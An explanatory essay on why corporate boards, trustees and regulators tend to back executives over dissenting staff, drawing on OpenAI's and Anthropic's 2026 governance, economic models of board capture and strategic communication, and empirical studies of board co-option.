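# Why Boards, Trustees and Regulators Side with Executives against Internal Dissent

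## Oversight bodies, internal dissent and what counts as taking sides

In October 2026, three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committees that oversee safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which had dismissed them the week before. Their letter, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, is a familiar kind of appeal, in which people who know an organisation from the inside bypass its executives and turn to those with power over them.

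An oversight body is a board of directors, a board committee, a group of trustees or a regulator with formal power to question, block or replace executives. Internal dissent is an objection by current or recent staff to a leader's decision, made through a report, petition, resignation or disclosure. Oversight bodies exist because owners, donors and the public cannot watch managers for themselves. These bodies often back executives against dissenting staff, even though staff can watch managers directly and could be useful allies.

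### What overseers may do, and how they find things out

A company's board has the widest powers. It hires and dismisses the chief executive, sets executive pay, approves large commitments and can demand any company document. Trustees' powers depend on the deed that established their role. Some run a charity directly, while others do little more than choose directors. Regulators rarely choose executives, but they can carry out inspections, demand records, impose fines, and refuse permission or attach conditions to it. For example, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, according to a count by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring.

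Appointments to oversight bodies are less independent than they look. Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary listed company, but usually from a list that the sitting board drew up, often with the chief executive's input. Trustees commonly choose their own successors. Governments appoint the heads of regulators, sometimes from the regulated industry because people there have the expertise.

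Most directors and trustees work part-time. They read papers that management wrote and question the managers who come to the meeting. They also get information from auditors, staff hotlines and private conversations with employees. Embedded assessors have recently become another source. These are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI started with four organisations in November 2026, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

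Outsiders may learn little by asking a company for information they cannot compel it to release. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked OpenAI in August for logs of several security incidents involving its models. In September he complained that the company had not released them and had pointed him to a conference presentation. A board can insist on seeing such logs, which a single congressman cannot do, but it has to know that they exist and that they matter.

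### The business judgment rule

Courts give boards a good deal of trust. Under the business judgment rule, a judge reviewing a board's decision presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Unless the plaintiff overturns part of that presumption, the judge does not ask whether the decision was wise. The Delaware Supreme Court gave the rule its standard modern statement in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), and Delaware law governs a large share of big American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Defenders of the rule usually argue that judges are poor businesspeople, that hindsight makes bad luck look like bad judgement, and that directors who feared a lawsuit after every failure would avoid taking risks.

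A director with a personal stake in a decision loses the protection of the business judgment rule, and so does a board that did not inform itself. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent after they approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, relying on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive and no documents. The rule also covers only decisions, which include choosing to do nothing after hearing and discussing a warning. If directors never took the warning up, a separate duty of oversight applies instead.

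So a director's legal exposure depends on whether the board considered a warning properly, and hardly at all on whether it reached the right answer. That rule is sensible for courts, but it gives a cautious board a reason to document that it considered a warning. This probably explains some of the replies that dissenters find so frustrating.

Both AI companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside the shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware statute protects these balancing decisions in much the same way, provided they are informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve them. The law therefore allows the board of such a company to side with its safety staff at the expense of profit, and usually to side against them as well.

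### Routes for an objection

The form of an objection affects who can block it before it reaches the overseers, what the sender loses by raising it, and what the overseers learn from it.

Most companies tell staff to report concerns up the management line, which is also the easiest route for the employee. The report goes to a manager, who may have made the decision in question. Managers at each level can soften it, fold it into a summary or drop it. If it reaches a board, it may appear as one amber rating on a page of green ones.

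A report sent directly to the board avoids those filters, but the directors typically do not know the writer and may be unable to judge the technical point. They therefore ask the executives to explain it, and management ends up evaluating a report that bypassed it.

A petition shows how many people share a concern. It can break up pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group privately share a doubt but each wrongly believes that the others do not. It is weaker evidence of whether the concern is justified, since five hundred people who have all read the same memo know roughly what one of them knows. A board may also see a petition as a labour dispute, sometimes correctly.

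Resignation involves personal sacrifice, which makes it a fairly credible sign of sincerity, although people also leave for better offers and give principled reasons. It also removes someone who could have kept watch from inside the organisation. Disclosure to a regulator or the press goes further by involving outsiders who have their own powers or audience. It carries the greatest risk of retaliation, meaning dismissal or other harm done to someone because they raised a concern. It can also distract the board, which may spend its meeting discussing the leak instead of the concern.

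### How far a body took a side

"The board ignored them" covers several different things. The responses that overseers give fall along a rough scale.

| Response | What the oversight body does | The executive's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Gives no answer that the dissenters can detect | Stands |
| Procedural reply | Acknowledges the objection and refers it to a policy, a lawyer or an inquiry | Stands for the time being |
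| Reasoned refusal | Examines the substance and gives grounds for rejecting it | Stands |
| Partial concession | Delays, adds a safeguard, orders a review or publishes something | Stands in amended form |
| Reversal | Overturns the decision or removes the executive | Falls |

An oversight body sides with the executive, in the plain sense, when it knows of an objection and the decision stands. This describes the outcome without criticizing the body. The decision stands whether the body explains its refusal or stays silent, but an explanation lets other people examine the reasons and challenge them if they are bad.

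An inquiry can also begin as a procedural reply and end in a reversal a year later, so each case needs a date as well as a place on the scale. Retaliation should be recorded separately, because a company can correct the fault and still get rid of the person who reported it. A concession that follows a warning may not be due to it. The warning affected the decision only if the body would have acted differently without it, which is hard to establish from outside.

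### Three explanations

An oversight body is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees. This can happen without bribery. Directors may owe their seats to the chief executive, trustees may hope for a job, and officials may have spent twenty years among the people they now inspect. Unlike other explanations, this one predicts that better information should make little difference. A captured board that sees the logs and test results and hears the dissenters in person will still side with the executive, so the remedy is to change who the overseers are or who appoints them.

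Information asymmetry is the gap between what executives know and what overseers can find out without them. On this account, directors are honest and would act on a sound warning if they could recognise one, but they defer because only the people the warning concerns can interpret it for them. The same directors, with the same ties, should therefore behave differently once evidence reaches them through a channel that management does not control. They should also err in both directions, sometimes overruling an executive who was right, whereas a captured board errs in favour of executives.

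Reputational commitment is an overseer's stake in a leader they chose or publicly backed, which makes reversal look like an admission of error. It is related to what psychologists call escalation of commitment, the habit of putting more into a failing course of action because one was responsible for choosing it. In this explanation, an overseer's history with the leader matters more than their income or access to data. An overseer who picked the chief executive can be expected to defend them longer than a newcomer with the same information and ties, and to do so more strongly after endorsing them publicly.

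Capture and commitment both produce loyal boards, but they differ in which directors should be loyal. Co-option is the share of a board's directors who were appointed after the chief executive took office. Under capture, these later arrivals should be the loyal ones, because they may owe the executive their seats, while under commitment it should be the earlier directors who made the appointment. Real boards contain both kinds, and a director can be captured, ill-informed and committed all at once. The distinction matters in practice because each cause needs a different remedy. Giving directors excellent information is wasted effort if they are captured, and appointing scrupulously independent directors achieves little if they cannot tell a serious warning from a mistaken one.

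### Two cautions about the evidence

Published cases over-represent warnings that proved right, because people rarely write about an engineer who predicted a disaster that never came. Suppose, for illustration, that staff raise 100 warnings, of which 10 are correct, and that the public hears about 8 of the correct ones and 2 of the mistaken ones. A board that rejected all 100 would have been right 90 times, but wrong in 8 of the 10 cases on the public record. Case histories can therefore show how a board came to dismiss a good warning, but they are poor evidence of how often boards do so.

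The other caution is that a board may be right to back an executive. Employees know their own part of an organisation much better than the rest, and their careers, rivalries and favourite projects may bias their judgement. A board that gave way to every petition would hand control of the company to whoever organised best. But the right decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on who is correct about the facts. If only one warning in ten is sound, a delay is still worthwhile when the harm averted by heeding a sound warning is more than ten times the harm done by the delay. That condition will seldom hold for a dispute over office rents, but it plausibly holds for some warnings about AI, so a board could be right to act on a warning that it thinks is probably mistaken.

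### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

OpenAI has had two tiers since October 2025. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models. The Foundation appoints every member of the Group's board and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The two boards overlap almost entirely. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sits on both, so he is a member of the body that can remove him.

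The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees safety across both tiers. When OpenAI set up the committee in 2024, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). He left that September, and the committee gained the authority to delay launches (Fortune, 2024). Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, has no vote on the Group's board but may attend all its meetings and see the information it gets about AI safety decisions (Fortune, 2025).

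In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee, and he also became a non-voting observer at the Group. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Because he said this publicly when he joined, he has less to lose than most directors by siding with a critic.

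The committee has strong formal powers, including the power to halt a model's release. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice and met no pushback, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Not For Private Gain identifies access to information as the committee's weakness. The members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have any dedicated staff. OpenAI has also not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissal of three safety researchers falls within the committee's powers.

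The researchers also addressed their letter to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that, under OpenAI's rules for releasing models, judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group advises the executives and cannot replace them, so it is more a part of management than a check on it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sold shares to the public in November 2026, instead has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no equity and elect four of the company's seven directors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would start by electing one of five directors and work up to a majority. The trust can also remove the directors it elects, according to Anthropic's *Form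 S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to fill the other three board seats. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Employees have a class of votes for certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which would make the trust's majority less secure than its number of seats suggests.

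Unlike OpenAI's committee, which has power over decisions, Anthropic's trust has power over who sits on the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees advise the company's leaders but, according to Anthropic's filing, have no authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who believed a warning about a model could not stop the model's release. They would have to persuade the directors or help to replace them, and replacing them would probably be too slow to stop a launch planned for the following week.

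The trust has some protection against capture. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined, Anthropic said that trustees are paid only for their time and service and that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Trustees serve annual terms that can be renewed without limit. Four of the five places were filled in November 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the fifth fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee since January, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Although one such move is not evidence that he or anyone else was lenient with the company, it shows the remaining trustees that a senior job there is a possible next step, and a rule against holding equity does not remove that possibility.

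## Formal models of capture, dependence on information and reputation

Economists have built mathematical models of all three explanations. Each model specifies the players, what each of them knows and wants, and the order in which they move. Economists then work out the equilibrium, in which each player chooses sensibly given what the others are doing. The models can show how little it takes for boards to side with executives, but not how often they do. Nobody in the models below takes a bribe, and most of the directors want roughly what the shareholders want.

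### How a successful chief executive gets a lenient board

Chief executives help choose directors, so it is slightly puzzling that boards ever dismiss them. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, addressed this with a model in which the chief executive and the sitting directors bargain over who fills vacancies.

*The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes the model, which has two periods. At the start nobody knows how able the chief executive is. The directors see the first period's profits and revise their estimate. They can then hire a replacement from a pool of candidates, or keep the incumbent and negotiate over salary and board seats. Next they decide whether to seek a further signal of ability, which takes effort and is more unpleasant for directors who are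 close to the chief executive. If the signal is bad, they can still dismiss the chief executive. Profits in the second period depend on the ability of whoever is then in charge.

The chief executive values being in control, and no contract can compensate for losing it. Further information about the chief executive's ability can only put the job at risk, so the chief executive wants directors who are less likely to seek it. A chief executive who has performed well has the leverage to ask for such directors, because a replacement would probably be worse.

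Directors could secure a chief executive's loyalty with extra salary, but they give up some of the board's independence first. Each extra dollar of salary costs a full dollar. With independence, the board starts from the level it thinks best, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from that level, so a move a tenth as large does about a hundredth as much harm. A small concession on who sits on the board therefore seems almost harmless. A chief executive who has performed badly has nothing to bargain with and may be dismissed.

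The model has only one round of bargaining. If the same bargaining followed every good year, each round would start with the more lenient board left by the previous round, and every board would think it was about as independent as it should be.

Some of this leniency is reasonable. The more highly directors rate a chief executive, the less likely another signal is to change their minds, and the less reason they have to seek it. But the model treats ability as a single quantity. A chief executive's record of multiplying revenue is weak evidence about whether a particular safety test was adequate. A board that relies on that record to judge the test will investigate least when the company is growing fastest, and the leading AI companies are growing fast. At Anthropic, the trust's power to elect directors restricts the bargaining somewhat.

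### Why directors keep doubts to themselves

Hermalin and Weisbach treat the board as one person. Warther's model, published the same year, has a board made up of the chief executive and two outside directors. The chief executive always votes to stay, so both outsiders must vote for dismissal to force it. Each outsider has a private impression of the chief executive, and an outsider who votes for dismissal and loses may be forced off the board.

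Suppose that the chief executive is as likely to be bad as good, that each of two directors has an impression that is right 70% of the time, and that losing a vote harms a director twice as much as a successful dismissal would benefit them. If one director has a bad impression, there is a 58% chance that the other shares it. Voting to dismiss then brings a 58% chance of the benefit and a 42% chance of a harm twice as large. The expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, so both directors vote to keep the chief executive. They do so even when both have bad impressions, in which case the chance that the chief executive is bad is 84%.

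Each director here thinks the other probably has doubts, but neither is confident enough to go first, which makes this slightly different from pluralistic ignorance. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu extended the idea to boards of any size and found that the problem gets worse as boards grow. The published version, *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*, also lets directors talk before they vote and accounts for how hard it is to find a good replacement.

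*Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards* (Malenko 2010) is mainly about how directors communicate before they vote. In the first stage of its model, a director can make an effort to help colleagues fully understand what they know, for example by going through a valuation line by line and preparing a case against it. In the second, the directors vote, and each dislikes voting differently from the rest. If they can only vote, this wish to conform harms the board's decisions, because directors give too little weight to their own information and may approve something they all doubt.

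Malenko finds that some pressure to conform helps when directors can discuss a proposal. A director who has doubts but is unwilling to dissent alone must first persuade the others, and a persuaded board is more likely than a single dissenter to stop a bad proposal. The benefit disappears if the pressure is too strong or discussion takes too much effort. Malenko therefore approves of the rule that the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq introduced in 2003, which requires outside directors to meet regularly without managers. If such meetings are routine, a chief executive cannot infer anything from one taking place.

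Staff can also make discussion easier. A director with a vague worry about a product may lack the time or knowledge to turn it into an argument, and a clear memo from an engineer supplies most of that argument. Malenko also finds that boards often do best to give a decision to one director or a small committee, because the others must then explain what they know instead of just voting. The best people for such a committee are those who mind disagreement least. By that criterion, Christiano was a suitable addition to OpenAI's safety committee.

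### What a board can learn from an interested executive

Directors often have only what management tells them, whereas in the models so far they have their own impressions. The standard model of this situation comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because sending the message costs nothing and the receiver cannot check it.

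Suppose that a new AI system's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that only the chief executive knows it. The board wants the scale of the release to match that number. The chief executive always wants a release larger than the board does by a fixed amount, the bias. Exact reporting cannot last, because if the board believed the reports, the chief executive would add the bias to each one. The board would learn to subtract it, which would give the chief executive reason to add more.

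The chief executive can still make a rough report credibly. With a bias of 0.1, the chief executive can tell the board whether safety is above or below 0.3. The board responds to "below" with a release of 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If safety is exactly 0.3, the chief executive would like a release of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses. At any other level of safety, the chief executive does better by reporting truthfully.

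The number of credible bands falls as interests diverge. At a bias of 0.01 there can be seven, at 0.05 three and at 0.1 two. At 0.25 or above there is only one, so the board learns nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021) found an error in the original proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, so the theorem still holds.

The bands are also unequal. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching notes, that each band is wider than the last by four times the bias. At a bias of 0.05, they run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1. The most reassuring message covers more than half of the scale. A board in this position gets fairly precise information when things are bad and very little when management reports that all is well, even though the chief executive never lies.

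Wolitzky also points out that what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium always exists, however close the two sides' interests are. The sender gives the same message whatever the truth, so the receiver sensibly ignores it. A board and an executive can end up in this equilibrium even when their interests are close enough for useful communication.

These results apply only to claims that the board cannot check. Logs and test results are different, because an executive cannot easily produce clean ones for a flawed system, and refusing to hand them over is itself suspicious. If two informants both know the truth, the board can also sometimes keep them honest by responding to any conflict between their reports with an action that both would hate. Halting a launch whenever staff and executives disagree does not fully meet this condition, because an employee who dislikes the product might welcome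 the halt. An outside investigation that goes through everybody's messages would probably come closer.

Staff may also distort their reports, even when they want the same thing as the board. In the model in *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an adviser has the same preferences as the decision maker but worries about seeming biased. If that worry is strong enough, the adviser's reports convey nothing. A safety researcher who expects to be called "alarmist" may keep quiet about a real problem in order to be believed about the next one. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) similarly shows that experts who only want to look accurate can credibly pass on just part of what they know.

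### Why a stricter board may be told less

A board that responds to vague reports by becoming tougher can make things worse, according to the model in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; journal version 2007). In the model, the board monitors by trying to take over the choice of project, and gives advice if it fails. It does both better if it knows which set of projects is worth studying, and often only the chief executive knows that.

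So the chief executive has to weigh two things. Sharing the information brings better advice. It also makes the board more likely to interfere, because an informed board has more to gain from taking control. The more independent the board is, the larger this second effect becomes. Above a certain level of independence, the chief executive stops sharing. If independence *I* runs from 0 to 1, that level is

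*I′* = (*V₀* − *V*) / [*V* × (*b* − *V*)]

where *V₀* is the chief executive's uncertainty about the best project without the board's advice, *V* is what remains of it after good advice, and *b* is how much the chief executive values being in control. The formula applies when *b* is larger than *V*, and a result above 1 means that the chief executive always shares. With a bias of 0.05, *V₀* is about 0.083 and *V* about 0.016. A chief executive for whom *b* is 5 will confide in boards with an independence of up to 0.85. If *b* is 10, the limit is 0.42.

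Shareholders who understand this may deliberately choose a friendlier board, since an uninformed independent board monitors badly. If the chief executive is likely enough to be the only one with the information, shareholders always choose a board friendly enough that the chief executive will share it.

The numbers in this example deserve little weight. No chief executive withholds anything until *b* exceeds about 4.2, roughly fifty times the entire loss from having no advice. The threshold is this high because monitoring is so costly in the model that even a fully independent, informed board takes control less than 2% of the time. The model demonstrates a mechanism but does not establish whether the effect is large in real companies.

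The model also measures only the benefit to shareholders, who gain from a friendly board because its advice makes projects more profitable. It leaves out people outside the company who would suffer if an AI system went badly wrong, and they might well prefer a board that intervened more and advised less. The case for friendly boards is therefore weaker at a company whose mistakes largely harm outsiders, and directors of the two big AI companies must, under their charters, consider those people.

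Adams and Ferreira describe two ways around the problem. The first is to give the board information that does not come from the chief executive. They warn that without better access to information, more independence "is not sufficient to improve governance". Embedded assessors are an attempt to provide that access. The second is to separate monitoring from advising, as German companies do with their supervisory and management boards. A body that only monitors should be fully independent, since the chief executive does not confide in it for advice anyway. OpenAI's safety committee is close to this design. Anthropic's trustees are further from it, because they advise the company's leaders as well as choosing directors. Leaders who want to keep a friendly majority therefore have a reason to be careful about what they ask the trustees' advice on.

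### What a reversal reveals

Reputational commitment can occur even when directors are neither friendly to executives nor poorly informed. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut published the basic argument in 1989. In their model, a manager chooses a project using private information and later learns that another would be better. Switching would reveal that the original information was poor, and a manager known for poor information has worse prospects. The manager therefore continues with a project he or she privately knows is wrong.

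The same reasoning can apply to a board that chose a chief executive. Suppose that half of all boards are good judges who choose well 90% of the time, that the other half choose well only 50% of the time, and that outsiders cannot tell them apart. A board that dismisses its own choice shows outsiders that it chose badly. Poor judges make five bad choices for every one that good judges make, so outsiders' confidence that this board is a good judge drops from 50% to about 17%. Directors who care about their standing will tolerate considerable expected damage to avoid that drop.

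The motive is weaker if the truth will soon come out anyway, since keeping the leader then only postpones the embarrassment. It is also weaker if something has changed since the appointment, because the board can respond to a new test result or a change of plan without conceding that it was wrong before. Dissenters who tell the board that it should never have trusted the chief executive make it harder for the board to agree with them.

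*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who makes a series of investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager acts more boldly than the information justifies. Later the manager becomes too conservative and refuses to adjust to new information, because a big change would suggest that the early judgements were poor. If this pattern carries over to overseers, new ones should overreact to warnings and long-serving ones should underreact. It may carry over only partly, since directors make fewer visible decisions than managers and share the blame for them.

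In these models the decision maker knows that the course is wrong. Psychologists who study escalation of commitment usually describe people who persuade themselves that the course is still right. If decisions were private and nobody could attribute them, the reputational motive would vanish, but self-persuasion might not.

### When backing the executive is right

In several models, a board can do better by deferring to the chief executive. In Fluck and Khanna (2008), directors must work to gather information and are tempted to leave that work to each other. Under fairly general conditions, a captive board that approves everything then serves shareholders better than an independent one. In a model by Dominguez-Martinez and co-authors, described by Adams and colleagues, a board may do well to let a chief executive go ahead with a doubtful project, because the result shows how good the chief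 executive is. This is a sensible way to learn about someone who might open too many shops, but a bad one when the mistake could be irreversible.

A simpler argument for deference relies only on Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. Suppose that one launch in ten has a serious flaw, and that staff raise an alarm about 80% of flawed launches and 20% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 launches, they would raise alarms about 80 of the 100 flawed ones and 180 of the 900 sound ones. So 80 of the 260 alarms are correct, and an alarm raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 31%. Without an alarm, the chance falls to 2.7%, since only 20 of the remaining 740 launches are flawed.

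Let *C* be the cost of a delay and *H* the harm that the delay prevents if the launch is flawed. Delay is worthwhile when the chance of a flaw multiplied by *H* is greater than *C*. This requires *H* to be more than 3.25 times *C* after an alarm and more than 37 times *C* after silence. The alarm should therefore change the board's decision only when *H* is between 3.25 and 37 times *C*. Below that range the board should launch despite the alarm, and above it the board should delay even if nobody has complained.

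The range depends heavily on how often staff object to sound launches.

| | Staff object to 20% of sound launches | Staff object to 60% of sound launches |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw after an alarm | 31% | 13% |
| Chance of a flaw after silence | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Alarm changes the decision when *H*/*C* is between | 3.25 and 37 | 7.75 and 19 |

If a launch would do harm equal to five times the cost of delay, a board that believes the 20% figure should delay after an alarm, and one that believes the 60% figure should go ahead. Both boards reason correctly from different estimates, but a part-time director's estimate may come from an executive's remark that the safety team objects to everything. If the true figure is 20%, a board that wrongly believes 60% and always launches loses an average of 0.5*C* per launch, compared with 0.36*C* for a board that listens. To an outsider, this deference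 caused by bad information looks the same as capture.

The upper limit matters as well. If *H* is hundreds of times *C* and a tenth of launches are flawed, the board should delay every launch until it has much better evidence than the absence of complaints. People worried about AI sometimes cite enormous possible harm as a reason for boards to heed warnings, but at this flaw rate it is a reason to delay by default, with or without a warning. If only 1% of launches are flawed, alarms matter at higher stakes, and the range runs from about 26 to almost 400.

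All of this assumes that a delay is certain to prevent the harm. If the company would find and fix the flaw during the delay only half the time, both ends of the range double, and the board has a better reason to ignore the alarm. Staff therefore have a stronger case if they can say what the delay would be used for, not only that something is wrong.

### Reassurances, signatures and resignations

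When someone inside a company warns that a launch is unsafe, directors usually ask the executives about it. The executives usually reply that they have looked into the warning and that the launch is safe. How much this should reassure the directors depends on how often the executives would say the same about an unsafe launch.

If management would reassure the board about any launch, its reassurance leaves the chance of a flaw at 31%. If it reassures the board about every sound launch and 95% of flawed ones, the chance falls to 30%. If it reassures the board about 95% of sound launches but only 30% of flawed ones, the chance falls to 12%, and a board facing harm five times as large as the loss from delay can reasonably go ahead. Directors should therefore ask when management last told them that a launch was not ready. If it never has, the launches may all have been sound, or management may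 be babbling, which means giving the same reassurance whether or not a launch is flawed.

Signatures on a petition are rarely independent, so each additional one may add little evidence. If a second employee raised an alarm independently, with the same 80% and 20% rates, the chance of a flaw would rise from 31% to 64%. A third independent alarm would raise it to 88%, and five hundred would make a flaw almost certain. But if five hundred signatures all rest on the same memo, the chance is still 31%.

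Most petitions lie in between. Survey statisticians calculate that *n* equally correlated opinions are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of only 0.2, five hundred opinions are worth about five independent ones, and another five hundred would add almost nothing.

The number of employees who did not sign a petition matters too. If a company had 5,000 employees who could all judge a launch, and each had a 20% chance of objecting to a sound one, a sound launch should produce about 1,000 signatures, so a petition with 500 would be reassuring. In reality most employees don't know whether a particular system is safe, so the useful figure is the share of the people who worked on it who signed.

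Signatures also reflect what people already thought. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) trained an algorithm to predict economists' political behaviour, including which petitions they signed, from the text of their academic articles. The more accurately a board could have predicted who would sign, the less it learns about the launch from the signatures. It may still learn other things it needs to know, such as how many people might leave.

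A resignation is stronger evidence than a signature, because few people give up a salary and unvested shares unless they are convinced. Suppose somebody resigns in protest over 10% of flawed launches and 0.5% of sound ones. One resignation then raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 69%, more than twice the figure for an ordinary alarm. The board should delay if the harm from a flaw is at least one and a half times the cost of delay.

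But sincere people can be wrong, and giving up a job is a smaller sacrifice for someone whose shares have already made them rich. A letter sent after a dismissal, like the one from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, is harder still to interpret, because the senders have already lost the job and are putting less at risk. It would matter more whether they had raised the same concern earlier, knowing the risk.

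Another drawback of signals that require personal sacrifice, such as resignation, is that a board learns little from their absence. In the example above, the absence of a resignation lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 9%, because people rarely resign even when something is badly wrong. Silence on a safe, easy channel lowers it to 2.7%. Laws and policies that protect staff from retaliation therefore make each warning weaker evidence of a flaw, since it took less courage to send, but make silence much stronger evidence that there is no flaw.

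### Which predictions can be tested

Hermalin and Weisbach's model is the easiest to test, because it predicts that boards become less independent after a chief executive does well, and researchers can observe both profits and appointments. Adams and colleagues list three studies that broadly agree with it, although one of them found no significant link between a chief executive's time in office and the make-up of the board. Studies of co-option test a closely related idea.

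Warther's model and its extension to larger boards imply that directors will seldom cast lone votes against management, and that larger boards will be slower to dismiss a bad chief executive. Researchers can test the first prediction in any country where companies disclose how directors voted, and the second wherever boards differ in size. Malenko's claim that pressure to conform can improve discussion is harder to test because most of the discussion is private.

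Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that it would be hard to test how much chief executives tell their boards, so they suggest testing another implication of their theory. If boards have some chance of learning the facts on their own, board independence should be high where chief executives care little about control, lower where they care more, and high again where they care so much that no board could persuade them to share information. To test this, a researcher would need a measure, not influenced by the board, of how much a chief executive values control.

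Board turnover allows a fairly direct comparison of commitment and capture, because the two explanations differ on whether a leader's original backers or later arrivals will be more loyal. Laboratory experiments are better for studying cheap talk and the private refusal to reverse a decision, because the experimenter knows what each player knew.

A company could also measure the numbers in the launch example for itself, by recording every alarm and later checking whether the flaw was there. It would have to check delayed launches as well as those that went ahead. Otherwise it could record an alarm as false when that alarm had led it to fix a serious flaw.

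Any test on real boards is difficult because companies do not choose their boards at random. Hermalin and Weisbach noted in a survey for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that formal theory had motivated little of the statistical work on boards, and that researchers struggle to measure independence from the chief executive. Adams and colleagues add that two companies with different boards may each have the best board for their own circumstances, in which case the less profitable company would do worse by copying the other's board. Either capture or justified trust could explain why a thriving chief executive has a lenient board. To distinguish between them, researchers need boards that changed for reasons unrelated to the company's performance, such as a new law or a director's sudden death.

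## Statistical studies of company boards and board minutes

Most statistical studies of boards use facts that large American companies must publish, such as when each director joined, what the chief executive earns and when the chief executive leaves. These records do not show how boards respond to warnings from staff. The studies measure dismissals, pay and votes, which show how readily directors act against a chief executive. A board that is slow to dismiss a chief executive over poor profits might still listen to a worried engineer, so the studies offer only indirect evidence of how boards treat dissent.

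### Co-option and dismissal

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, at about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010. Average co-option was 47%, although 69% of directors were officially independent. Co-option rises steadily during a chief executive's time in office while official independence stays roughly constant, so most of a board's members can change over ten years without affecting how independent it officially is.

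Coles and colleagues mainly studied turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much more likely a board is to dismiss the chief executive when the company does badly. They measured performance as the company's share return over a year minus the market's. At average co-option, trailing the market by a further 10 percentage points raised the chance of dismissal by about 13%. The same shortfall raised it by only about 5% when co-option was one standard deviation higher (about three more co-opted directors on a board of ten), and by about 1% on a fully co-opted board. These are proportional changes to an annual dismissal rate of 2.5%, so the absolute differences are small.

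Official independence had no detectable effect on sensitivity, and officially independent co-opted directors seemed as lenient as other co-opted directors. The same three extra directors were also associated with 7% more pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year, which was no more closely tied to performance.

Legal definitions of director independence mostly cover jobs and business links, and they miss friendships. Coles and colleagues cite Hwang and Kim (2009) as suggesting that chief executives favour directors who share their views or social ties. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* (Hasan and Miah, 2025) describes similar work, including a study that found outside directors joined boards mainly through an "old boys' network". The co-option measure counts only directors who joined after the chief executive took office, so it probably misses some captured directors, such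 as old friends who were already on the board. Friendship can also have benefits, because a chief executive may tell a friend more, as in Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards.

### Which departures were dismissals?

Companies often present dismissals as voluntary, so Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced. This rule wrongly counts executives under 60 who left for better jobs as dismissed, and it misses dismissals of executives aged 60 or older.

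These errors may not be random, so they could bias the results as well as blur them. In the main regression, chief executives with co-opted boards were more likely to leave before 60 at every realistic level of performance, and only the link between departures and performance was weaker. Timing probably explains part of this, because co-option is lowest just after an appointment, when few chief executives leave. But some of the departures may have been successful chief executives leaving by choice. Because such exits would have had little to do with bad performance, they would have made co-opted boards look lenient whether or not they were.

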